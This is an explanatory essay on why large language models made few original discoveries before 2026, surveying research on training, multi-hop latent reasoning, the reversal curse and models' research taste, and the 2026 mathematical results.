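# Why language models with encyclopedic knowledge made few original discoveries, and what changed in 2026

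## The 2023 question and its background

A large language model is a program that produces text, and the best-known ones power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build these models by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts existing text well. That text covers a large share of everything people have published, including textbooks, medical case reports, journal articles and computer code. By 2023 a single model could answer questions on pharmacology, contract law and number theory, a range that no one person has mastered. Yet the models had made no important discovery. Most people who discussed the matter agreed on this until 2025, and in mathematics it stopped being true in 2026.

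On 8 August 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes Claude, why models that had memorized more or less all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery" (*Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*). Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and infer a cure.

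Patel's sketch compresses the reasoning from two causes of one symptom to a cure. The two causes may share a mechanism, in which case a treatment that corrects one may help with the other. Magnesium for migraine, which Patel cited in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* in April 2025, roughly fits this pattern. Both facts are already in print, often in journals that different specialists read, and somebody has to connect them. The result is a hypothesis that doctors still have to test on patients.

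Amodei agreed that there had been no "big" discoveries. He said models had ordinary creativity, enough to write a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, and drew the connections an ordinary person would draw. They were not yet skilled enough to do more, but larger models would be more skilled. He then restated what seemed to be the core of Patel's question, which was whether models that know so much more than people should show that advantage even at a middling level of skill. "I don't really have an answer to that," Amodei said, and guessed that a discovery takes both the connections and a fairly high level of skill. He thought biology looked the most promising field because it rewards knowing many things, whereas physics requires someone to think up a formula. He said models were "just on the cusp" of putting such knowledge together.

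The question's premise was still accepted in 2025. That February, the economist Alex Tabarrok reprinted the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* and recalled a quip from 2023 that the models had made such discoveries but people hadn't asked for them. Tabarrok now thought this "less clear", and added that Patel reported no good answers. In April, Patel's guests offered reasons for the lack of discoveries and did not dispute the premise.

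In 2026, AI systems settled mathematical problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) identifies that year as the point when leading models became able to do mathematical research. In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Patel conceded that asking for something further was "total goalpost moving". It is surprising that this happened in mathematics, because in the 2023 interview Amodei had described models as only starting to prove relatively simple theorems.

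### How companies build a language model

The first stage is pretraining. A training program feeds the network text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the network's numerical weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The penalty at each step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 6.9 for one in a thousand. Pretraining reduces the average penalty over the whole collection of text.

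A model must do more than imitate text to predict it well. Amodei told Patel that a model needs the answer to continue "two plus two equals", and needs to track what Mary believes to continue a story in which Chuck removes something from a room without Mary seeing. He roughly estimated that a person encounters hundreds of millions of words by age 18, while a model trains on hundreds of billions to trillions.

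When asked what would explain a halt in progress, Amodei said that because the penalty is an average, common tokens could dominate it, while the tokens that matter most for a skill such as expert programming are rare. He did not expect this to happen.

After pretraining, a network continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions, as in a worksheet. Companies therefore train it on example answers and then on human preferences. In the preference stage, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) describes these steps in *2025 LLM Year in Review* as the recipe in all the labs at the start of 2025. So the models of 2023 had learned to continue text and to give answers people preferred. Neither kind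 of training gave any extra reward for a finding that was new and true, unless a rater happened to like it.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open models, gave a name to the stage that came next: reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A checking program takes the place of the network that predicts human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, gives the reward as

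r(p, y) = v(p, y) ∈ {0, 1},

where p is the problem, y is the model's attempt and v is the checker. The checker can be very simple. In nanochat, a small training system that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) uses as an illustration, it extracts the final number from the answer to a school mathematics problem and compares it with the correct one.

In the most common version of RLVR, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training then makes text like the successes more likely and text like the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. *Context Bootstrapped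 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a critical failure. The reward also comes only at the end of an attempt, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, and does not show where the mistake was. RLVR therefore needs problems that have checkable answers and that the model already solves sometimes. According to Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025*, developers were applying it mainly to mathematics and code.

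RLVR also changed how models work through a problem. A model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text works like scratch paper. Karpathy observes that models trained with RLVR learned to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches, without anyone scripting these strategies.

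Models still generate text one token at a time. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, compared this to a person locked in a box who receives a slip of paper, predicts what comes next, forgets it and receives another slip. The resulting essay may be nothing like what that person would otherwise have written. Sanderson worried that a link between distant fields is inherently an improbable continuation. Patel thought the procedure mattered less than the training material. His example was coding agents, which learned to stop and search a whole program for their mistakes because doing so worked in their training tasks.

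A model's weights stay fixed after training. The model can use the text in its current conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the weights, so a partly developed idea is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. Developers partly make up for this with a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly and supplies tools, notes and checks. The blogger Scott Alexander sketched one for Patel that would search for forgotten relationships between words. The model would compare every combination of words it has, write similar-sounding ones on a scratch pad, and think harder whenever many of one type accumulated.

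### Three meanings of discovery

People who argue about whether models make discoveries often have different achievements in mind. Three invented cases separate them.

Suppose a mathematician conjectures that five colours suffice for every network of a certain type, and a model given the conjecture constructs a network that needs six. The model has solved the problem, but the mathematician supplied both the target and a way to know when to stop. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that a yes-or-no question contains all the information in the eventual theorem except one bit, the answer. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, whoever asked the question had already supplied 199 of them.

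Suppose a pharmacist asks a model to summarize a trial of a blood-pressure drug. The trial report mentions in passing that the drug lowers a certain protein, and a veterinary paper in the model's training text ties an excess of that protein to hearing loss in dogs. The model adds to its summary that the drug might be worth testing against hearing loss, which the pharmacist hadn't asked about. An unrequested connection like this is the closest match to what Patel described in 2023. Such connections are hard to find because a million facts form about 500 billion pairs, almost all of them worthless, and the model has no question to direct it to the useful pair.

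For the last case, imagine that physicians had recorded fevers for centuries without the concept of an incubation period. A model studying the records then proposes that there is an interval between exposure and the first symptom. Doctors can now ask questions they could not have put into words before, such as how long the interval lasts in each disease and whether patients infect others during it, even though the model has answered no question that was already open.

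On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sanderson described a real pair of this kind from the history of algebra. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois approached the same subject through the symmetries of an equation's roots, and group theory grew out of that work. Reviewers rejected Galois's papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow. Joseph Liouville tidied up the notes some twenty years later, and Camille Jordan produced something like the modern theory about twenty years after that. A checker that tested only whether the fifth-degree problem had been settled would have rewarded Abel but not Galois. Patel concluded that testing a new concept can take a century, which is far too long for a training reward. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) gives a smaller example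 from personal experience, a theorem that takes only a few pages to prove "once you get the preliminaries right".

These distinctions affect how one judges a model's track record. Suppose a model settles a hundred published conjectures in a year but, over a million ordinary conversations, volunteers no link that anyone later confirms. It has excelled at solving posed problems and failed at finding connections nobody asked for, and how well it did at forming new concepts may not be known for decades.

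The disagreement over the 2026 results in mathematics is partly of this kind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) treats them as examples of the discovery by connection that the 2023 question was about, and many of the proofs join ideas from separate fields. But mathematicians had posed the problems, so the proofs show that models can make connections when a problem requires them, but not whether models notice connections unprompted. Ord finds "very little evidence" that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open new fields, but acknowledges that good tests of the ability to ask the right questions are lacking. Patel accepts this but notes that the systems solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, without that ability.

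### The candidate explanations

Six explanations for the missing discoveries have had serious defenders. First, pretraining rewards predicting the probable next token, and text linking distant fields is improbable. Second, a network may store two facts and still fail to combine them unless both are written out in its context. Third, models may generate plenty of ideas but lack research taste, the ability to judge in advance which ones are worth pursuing. Fourth, a model with fixed weights cannot build up an understanding of one problem over months. Patel called this lack of continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in June 2025. Fifth, many findings depend on a new measurement, which a system that only reads and writes cannot make. Sixth, the comparison with people may be unfair, because people who know a great deal also overlook nearly all the links available to them.

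Mathematics puts some limits on these explanations. A proof needs no laboratory, so the lack of experiments cannot explain why models proved so little in 2023. Fixed weights cannot be an absolute barrier to solving hard problems either. The proofs already existed by November 2026, when Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still described current models as lacking basic learning abilities.

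## 2022 to 2026: Can models combine facts they learned separately?

A language model may learn from one document that A is connected to B and from another that B is connected to C, yet fail to infer that A is connected to C. If this happens often, a model can know both facts needed for a medical discovery and never combine them.

To test whether a model can combine facts it learned separately, researchers ask two-hop questions, which need one fact to reach a middle term and a second to reach the answer. In "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", the middle term, or bridge, is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues put such questions, about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics, to OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They called the failure they saw the compositionality gap, which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the proportion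 of questions for which a model gets both single facts right but the combined question wrong. Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, since the model has supplied both facts. The 2025 paper found the same gap in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

Most tests of this kind require the model to answer immediately, without writing a chain of thought. A model that can write one can first write "the performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon" and continue from there. Otherwise, it has to identify Lennon and use that intermediate answer inside the network, which is called latent multi-hop reasoning.

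### One question, layer by layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token, the network holds a list of numbers called a vector, which each layer updates in turn. A layer can copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens and look up facts stored in its own weights. The vectors go through the stack once, from bottom to top, and the top layer's output determines the next token.

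Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced how six open models processed such questions. To find out what a vector contained, they copied it into another prompt that led the model to describe whatever the vector stood for, and checked whether the model wrote about Lennon. When Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers, answered correctly, the vector at the word "Imagine" contained the bridge by about layer 9. Information from that position began to reach the last word of the prompt at about layer 10, and the vector at the last word contained the answer by about layer 14. These layer numbers are averages, and the method detected the bridge at "Imagine" in only 46% of the correctly answered questions.

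When the model had both facts but still answered incorrectly, the bridge appeared later, at about layer 12. Suppose the weights that link Lennon to Ono are in layer 10. The vector doesn't yet represent Lennon when layer 10 runs, so the layer can't retrieve the link, and it won't run again for this token. The later layers may not hold a copy of the fact, so the model outputs something else. Writing the bridge down avoids the problem because the words "John Lennon" then enter the first layer as new input and pass through layer 10.

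Biran and colleagues tested this account by recording a vector from a later layer, running the same prompt again and inserting the vector at an earlier layer, so that more layers could process it. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had first answered incorrectly, depending on the model and on which word's vector they moved. They counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs, so some successes may be luck. The result still suggests that many of the failures came from the order of the steps.

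Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used a different method and got more mixed results in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They gave models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first checked whether the description made the network recall Stevie Wonder internally, and then whether stronger recall of Wonder made it use what it had stored about his mother. For some types of relation, more than 80% of prompts showed both steps. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step, and only that step improved with model size.

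### Facts that work in one direction only

A model can learn a fact in one direction and still fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and gave GPT-3 further training, known as fine-tuning, on sentences about them. One set of 30 facts put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", and another set of 30 put the name first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. After training on the description-first set, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. After training on the name-first set, it did no better at producing the name from the description, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one from the same list.

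The pattern was similar for real knowledge. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time, even with ten tries at each question. GPT-4 may have been trained to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower the second figure. But Llama models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. When the fact was in the prompt, GPT-4 reversed it without trouble.

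The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact in the reversed text, and got far better results on reversed questions. They also pointed out that more data alone doesn't cure the problem, because most facts are rare and even the whole internet may state them in only one order.

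This matters for discovery because the useful direction of a fact is often one that nobody wrote down. The invented veterinary paper in the previous section might say that dogs with hearing loss have too much of a certain protein. A model that reads about the protein in a drug trial has to start from the protein and recall the hearing loss.

### Facts from separate documents

Questions about real people are a flawed test of whether a model can combine facts, because someone may have already combined them in writing. If the training text includes "Yoko Ono, wife of the man who sang *Imagine*", the model only needs to remember that phrase. Balesni, Korbak and Evans avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) by inventing the facts. They made up 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay; Hay was born in Showing" and fine-tuned four models on them, including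 Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the chains, the training text included a question that combined the two facts, with its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the individual facts, in separate documents.

The models learned the individual facts. They also did well on questions that combined facts from the 243 chains when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

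Under the layer account, models should do better than that. If facts are stored in layers at random, the first fact will lie below the second about half the time, so a model should get about half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues then trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed. So a late bridge can't be the whole explanation, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the two facts use the bridge in incompatible forms. Learning "Russ is married to Hay" trains the network to produce the word "Hay", whereas learning "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to start from having read "Hay", so the vector that works for the first fact may be useless for the second.

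Models succeeded after either of two changes to the experiment. The first put both facts in the same training document or in the prompt. The second taught the model one invented fact, for instance that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, and relied on pretraining for the other, that Martin Odersky created Scala. With the second change, Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of the combined questions without writing out any reasoning, compared with about 65% of the questions on the pretrained fact alone. No document could have contained the combined answers, which shows that the model combined the facts internally. Why learning one of the facts in pretraining helps so much remains unexplained.

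The result for shared documents implies, as Balesni and colleagues note, that models combine facts more easily when people have already treated them as related. This is a problem for discovery, which by definition connects facts that nobody has yet treated as related.

### Combining as something a network learns

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that a network could learn to combine facts, but only if training continued long after it had memorized its examples, an effect known as grokking. Even then, the skill didn't extend to facts that had never been part of a combination during training. Comparisons, such as which of two people is older, did extend to new facts. A comparison needs two lookups that can run in parallel because neither depends on the other's result.

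Around the same time, *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) reported a result that seems to suggest the opposite. It tested fine-tuned models on five tasks in which clues to a hidden fact were scattered across the training data. For example, many documents might each give the distance from an unnamed city to a different known city, so that they identify the unnamed city only when combined. The models could state the hidden fact and use it in other tasks without chain of thought. This sometimes worked even where showing the model the same examples in a prompt did not.

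The two results are compatible because training rewards better prediction. Representing the hidden city correctly helps a network predict every one of those documents, so training pushes it towards the right answer. But a link between one cardiology paper and one veterinary paper doesn't help it predict either, so training doesn't push the network to store that link until somebody publishes it.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) provide some of the clearest evidence for this reading in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group, the training text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend, without naming the friend. The other group appeared only in separate biographies. After fine-tuning on sample questions,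 the best version of the GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about the first group, but only 1% about the second. No other version exceeded 2% on the second group, even one that recalled 97% of the single facts. The models had apparently learned associations about particular people, but no general method for chaining facts.

These networks were small, with at most 774 million parameters, so their scores can't be taken as those of a commercial model. Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether long natural documents, which mention many related facts together, could serve the same purpose as their artificial combinations. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on chains of two, three and four facts. They found that the training data needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain, while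 the number of layers needed grows linearly.

Running the same layers more than once can remove part of the difficulty. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that repeats the same four layers. They trained it on 40,000 artificial facts but left 5% of them out of every training question that combined facts. The network failed completely on questions that combined these reserved facts when it ran its layers once, but succeeded, after long training, when it ran them twice. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two passes through four layers, still failed. It often had the right bridge in its vectors, but its deeper layers had no copy of the reserved facts, as the layer account predicts. Looping sends a bridge that emerges late back through the layers that store the facts.

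Loops don't guarantee that a network can combine facts it learns afterwards. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tested a related design and concluded that a network that has learned to combine facts may not carry the skill over to new ones, though researchers had expected it to. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as an open question whether commercial-style models work through the hops in order from layer to layer at all.

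### The newest tests

By 2025 it was clear that models' ability to combine separately learned facts depended heavily on the kind of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang's group built a test that excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Without writing out their reasoning, the best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer linking them was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. They did far better when they could reason in writing.

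In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions that mostly link facts through numbers. One question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Greenblatt chose unrelated facts so that no document would be likely to contain the answer, and designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%.

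| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include a boost from filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the network more tokens to compute with, and it raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. Google offers no way to switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it and acknowledges a small chance that Gemini still did some hidden reasoning.

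Models do much worse when a question adds a step that depends on an earlier result than when it adds another fact to recall. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of questions right when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and a person's age at death, but only 36% when it then had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still be unable to answer such questions by 2026, and proposed one of each type as a test. Gemini answered the easier one correctly in all 128 attempts and the harder one in about 80%.

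At least some models also combine familiar facts more easily. When Greenblatt used facts that seemed more prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell slightly. The discovery Patel imagined would more likely combine two obscure facts.

Size alone doesn't quickly give models the ability to combine facts. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and three sentences that each said another person was born in the same year as one of them, such as Bob in the same year as Ann. The model then had to give Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years scores 33%. The best transformers reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text surrounded the facts. These models had only been pretrained, and each of the largest runs cost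 roughly $100,000. Greenblatt gave the much more capable Claude Opus 4.5 lookup tables in the prompt, and it chained two or three entries perfectly when the prompt repeated the material.

A larger jump came in September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on two OpenAI models with written reasoning turned off. GPT-5.6 Sol managed roughly two or three hops and GPT-6 Astra four or five. Astra's accuracy fell as more hops were added to one question. The shortest version asked the model to take the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count its letters, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time, and Sol was right 30% of the time. Astra's score fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade only as the last national capital down the Danube, and to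 20% when it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city.

Subramani calls the study unsystematic, and the exact number of hops depends on how one counts, but the gap between the models is too wide for that to matter much. The cause of the gap is less certain. Subramani favors the hypothesis that Astra loops through its layers, as the small networks of Kohli and colleagues do, which would give it several chances to retrieve each fact. The claim that Astra loops comes from a report in *The Information*. Raschka warns that the journalist may have meant another technique, and adds that a larger ordinary model could also do more of its computation before writing.

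### From quiz questions to discoveries

Difficulty combining separately learned facts can explain very little of the shortage of discoveries on problems that somebody has already posed. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested were at chance when they answered immediately, but did well when they could write out the steps. A conjecture gives a model a cue to recall relevant theorems, and the model can write them down. Once it has written down two facts, it no longer needs to combine them within a single pass through its layers. Models could already write out steps in 2023, so something else must account for most of their failure on hard posed problems.

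The explanation is more plausible for links that nobody requested. A model summarizing the blood-pressure trial will connect the protein to hearing loss only if something makes it recall the veterinary paper, and the request for a summary doesn't. A chain of thought can't help if the model never writes the relevant fact in it. If pretraining automatically joined related facts, the connection might already be there when the protein came up. The experiments on invented people suggest that pretraining doesn't do this, and the reversal curse suggests that the model may be unable to recall even the single fact when it starts from the protein.

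But these quiz scores are weaker evidence about missing connections than they seem, because the questions supply most of what the model needs. "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" gives the starting point and both relations, so the only missing link is Lennon. The tester also knows that the link exists and leads to one correct answer. Someone looking for a new treatment has no such guidance and faces a vast number of possible pairs. A model with perfect two-hop recall could join any pair on request but would still have no reason to pick the useful one. Developers can have a program search through pairs of concepts deliberately, so that the model doesn't have to notice the connection unprompted.

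Two-hop accuracy on Greenblatt's questions rose about sixfold between GPT-4, in 2023, and Gemini 3 Pro. This allows a rough check on whether weak latent recall was the main obstacle. If it was, models should have started making unrequested connections much more often over the same period. Quiz scores can't show whether they did, because quizzes only test answers to set questions.

Combining facts also gives less certain answers in research than in trivia. If Lennon performed *Imagine* and Ono was his spouse, then the performer's spouse was certainly Ono. But a drug that lowers a protein does not necessarily treat hearing loss, even if dogs with hearing loss have too much of that protein. The protein may be a by-product of the damage, or may behave differently in humans. A model that combined facts easily would therefore produce many such hypotheses, most of them wrong, and somebody or something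 would have to pick out the few that deserve a trial.

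## 2024 to 2026: Can models tell promising ideas from poor ones?

One explanation for why models made few original discoveries is that they had plenty of ideas but lacked the research taste to tell in advance which were worth pursuing.

Checking a finished result is different from judging whether an idea is promising, and often easier. A proof checker can confirm a completed proof, but it can't identify which conjecture is worth a year of a mathematician's time. Good judgment matters more when each idea takes more time or money to test. Suppose one hypothesis in a thousand is right, and a fairly good judge approves 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. About one approved hypothesis in 250 is then right. Researchers don't need the judge if a computer can run each test in a minute, but 250 tests are still far too many if each one is a clinical trial.

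### Ideas before and after someone tries them

The first large comparison of research ideas from people and models seemed to favor the models. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and to review them without knowing which came from people and which from a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviewers rated the program's ideas as more novel than the researchers' but slightly less feasible.

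The same team then had people carry the ideas out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 19 from experts and 24 from the model. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas:

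| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The experts' final lead is less certain, because none of the final differences was statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The study therefore shows that the model's apparent advantage disappeared, but not that its ideas were worse.

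Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed weak comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely beat a simple alternative. The model had also proposed some impractical experiments. Six of its ideas called for human raters, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead. Excluding those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

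The result reflects badly on the human reviewers' taste as well as the model's, because the reviewers' scores for the proposals were in most cases weakly related to the scores for the finished projects. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, so the gap could be larger or smaller in other kinds of research.

### Predicting which idea works better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two methods had worked better. The methods in each pair had the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and the better one was whichever had scored higher on most of the benchmarks in a published paper. GPT-4.1 got 52% right even when it could search earlier papers, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did no better than guessing. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1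 got 77% of 1,585 new pairs right. Each new pair included at least one method published after the model's original training data ended.

Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the harder pairs to 25 NLP experts, with five experts judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the fine-tuned system on 29. That difference is small, so the 77% result is more reliable. The system also correctly predicted whether an unpublished idea would beat an existing method in 21 of 33 cases, though random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

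Poor forecasting by itself can't explain much of the shortage of discoveries. The untrained models scored near chance, which fits the explanation that models lacked taste. But the experts also scored near chance, and their field kept advancing because researchers run experiments and drop what fails. Poor forecasting does matter when a researcher can run only a few tests.

### Training on what a field rewarded

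By 2026 several groups were training models on records of how scientists had received earlier work. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and rewarded a model for picking the more cited paper in each pair. This training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a Chinese open model, from 70% to 83%, while GPT-5.4 scored 82% without it. The trained Qwen model did equally well on papers from 2025, which were newer than those in the training pairs. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in physics, from 64% to 71%.

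Citations measure attention, which only partly tracks value. In one example, the trained model correctly preferred a paper on a training algorithm to one on generating practice data, on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer. This rule is sensible, but it would also help someone who only wanted to predict popularity.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller citation judge to train another model to propose follow-up ideas. A panel of three language models chose its ideas over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. But when an untrained judge supplied the rewards, the win rate was still 73%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the citation data. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and the execution study had already shown that scoring proposals alone can be misleading.

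Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journal prestige instead. They reduced each published article to its research question and theory, then asked models which of four journal tiers had published it, a task on which guessing scores 25%. In management research, the best fine-tuned model scored 59%. The majority vote of a panel of journal editors and board members scored 42%, and 11 leading models without the fine-tuning averaged 31%. In psychology, the best score was 85.5%. Journals also choose articles for their methods and results, which the summaries left out, so the models must have learned which topics and framings good journals favor, which partly reflects quality and probably also fashion.

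Models do less well where nobody has trained them on such a record. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%.

There may also be no single right answer for a model to learn. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven researchers in quantum algorithms compared proposals and sometimes made opposite choices on the same pair. One researcher may value a new concept, while another wants something that applies broadly.

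### The newest research agents

Models have improved most at choosing experiments for a problem somebody else has picked, a skill that some forecasts of AI progress depend on. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research problems, allowing 40 hours on one AI chip for each attempt. The model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while another model wrote the code. Human experts worked under the same conditions. Compared with the best human attempt on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. GPT-4 was 0.03 times as efficient.

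Each problem came with a quick and reliable score, which reduces the need for taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The best human attempts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

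None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Most of the stronger ones combined published methods. The human submissions contained no new components either, so on these tasks the models were no less inventive than the experts.

Models do worse when they have to choose among their own ideas. In Kanke's *rTaste* (2026), six models read recent NLP papers, proposed five small experiments at a time and ranked them. Another program then attempted all 415 experiments. Model judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valued of its five 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick, but picking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well. Kanke didn't compare the models with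 human researchers, who might also struggle to rank their own ideas.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them and compared these with what the field published in 2026. The models identified the tasks and general methods that researchers went on to pursue, but rarely the specific approaches. Expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper. Some of these could still be good ideas that everyone missed, since the reviewers were judging untested proposals, which the execution study suggests experts do badly.

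### Kepler's wrong guesses

In Patel's interview *Terence Tao* (2026), the mathematician used the history of astronomy to argue that generating ideas is no longer the main difficulty. In the 1590s Johannes Kepler believed that the planets' orbits fitted around the five Platonic solids, regular shapes such as the cube. Tycho Brahe's records of the planets' positions, made over decades and about ten times more precise than any before, showed that the theory was off by roughly 10%. Kepler tried other patterns and eventually found that the orbits are ellipses, and later that a planet's distance from the Sun determines the length of its year.

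Patel compared Kepler to a language model that tries random relationships for twenty years. Tao agreed that such guessing can work, but only with an equal amount of verification, "otherwise it's slop". Without Brahe's measurements, Kepler would have had no reason to give up his theory based on the Platonic solids.

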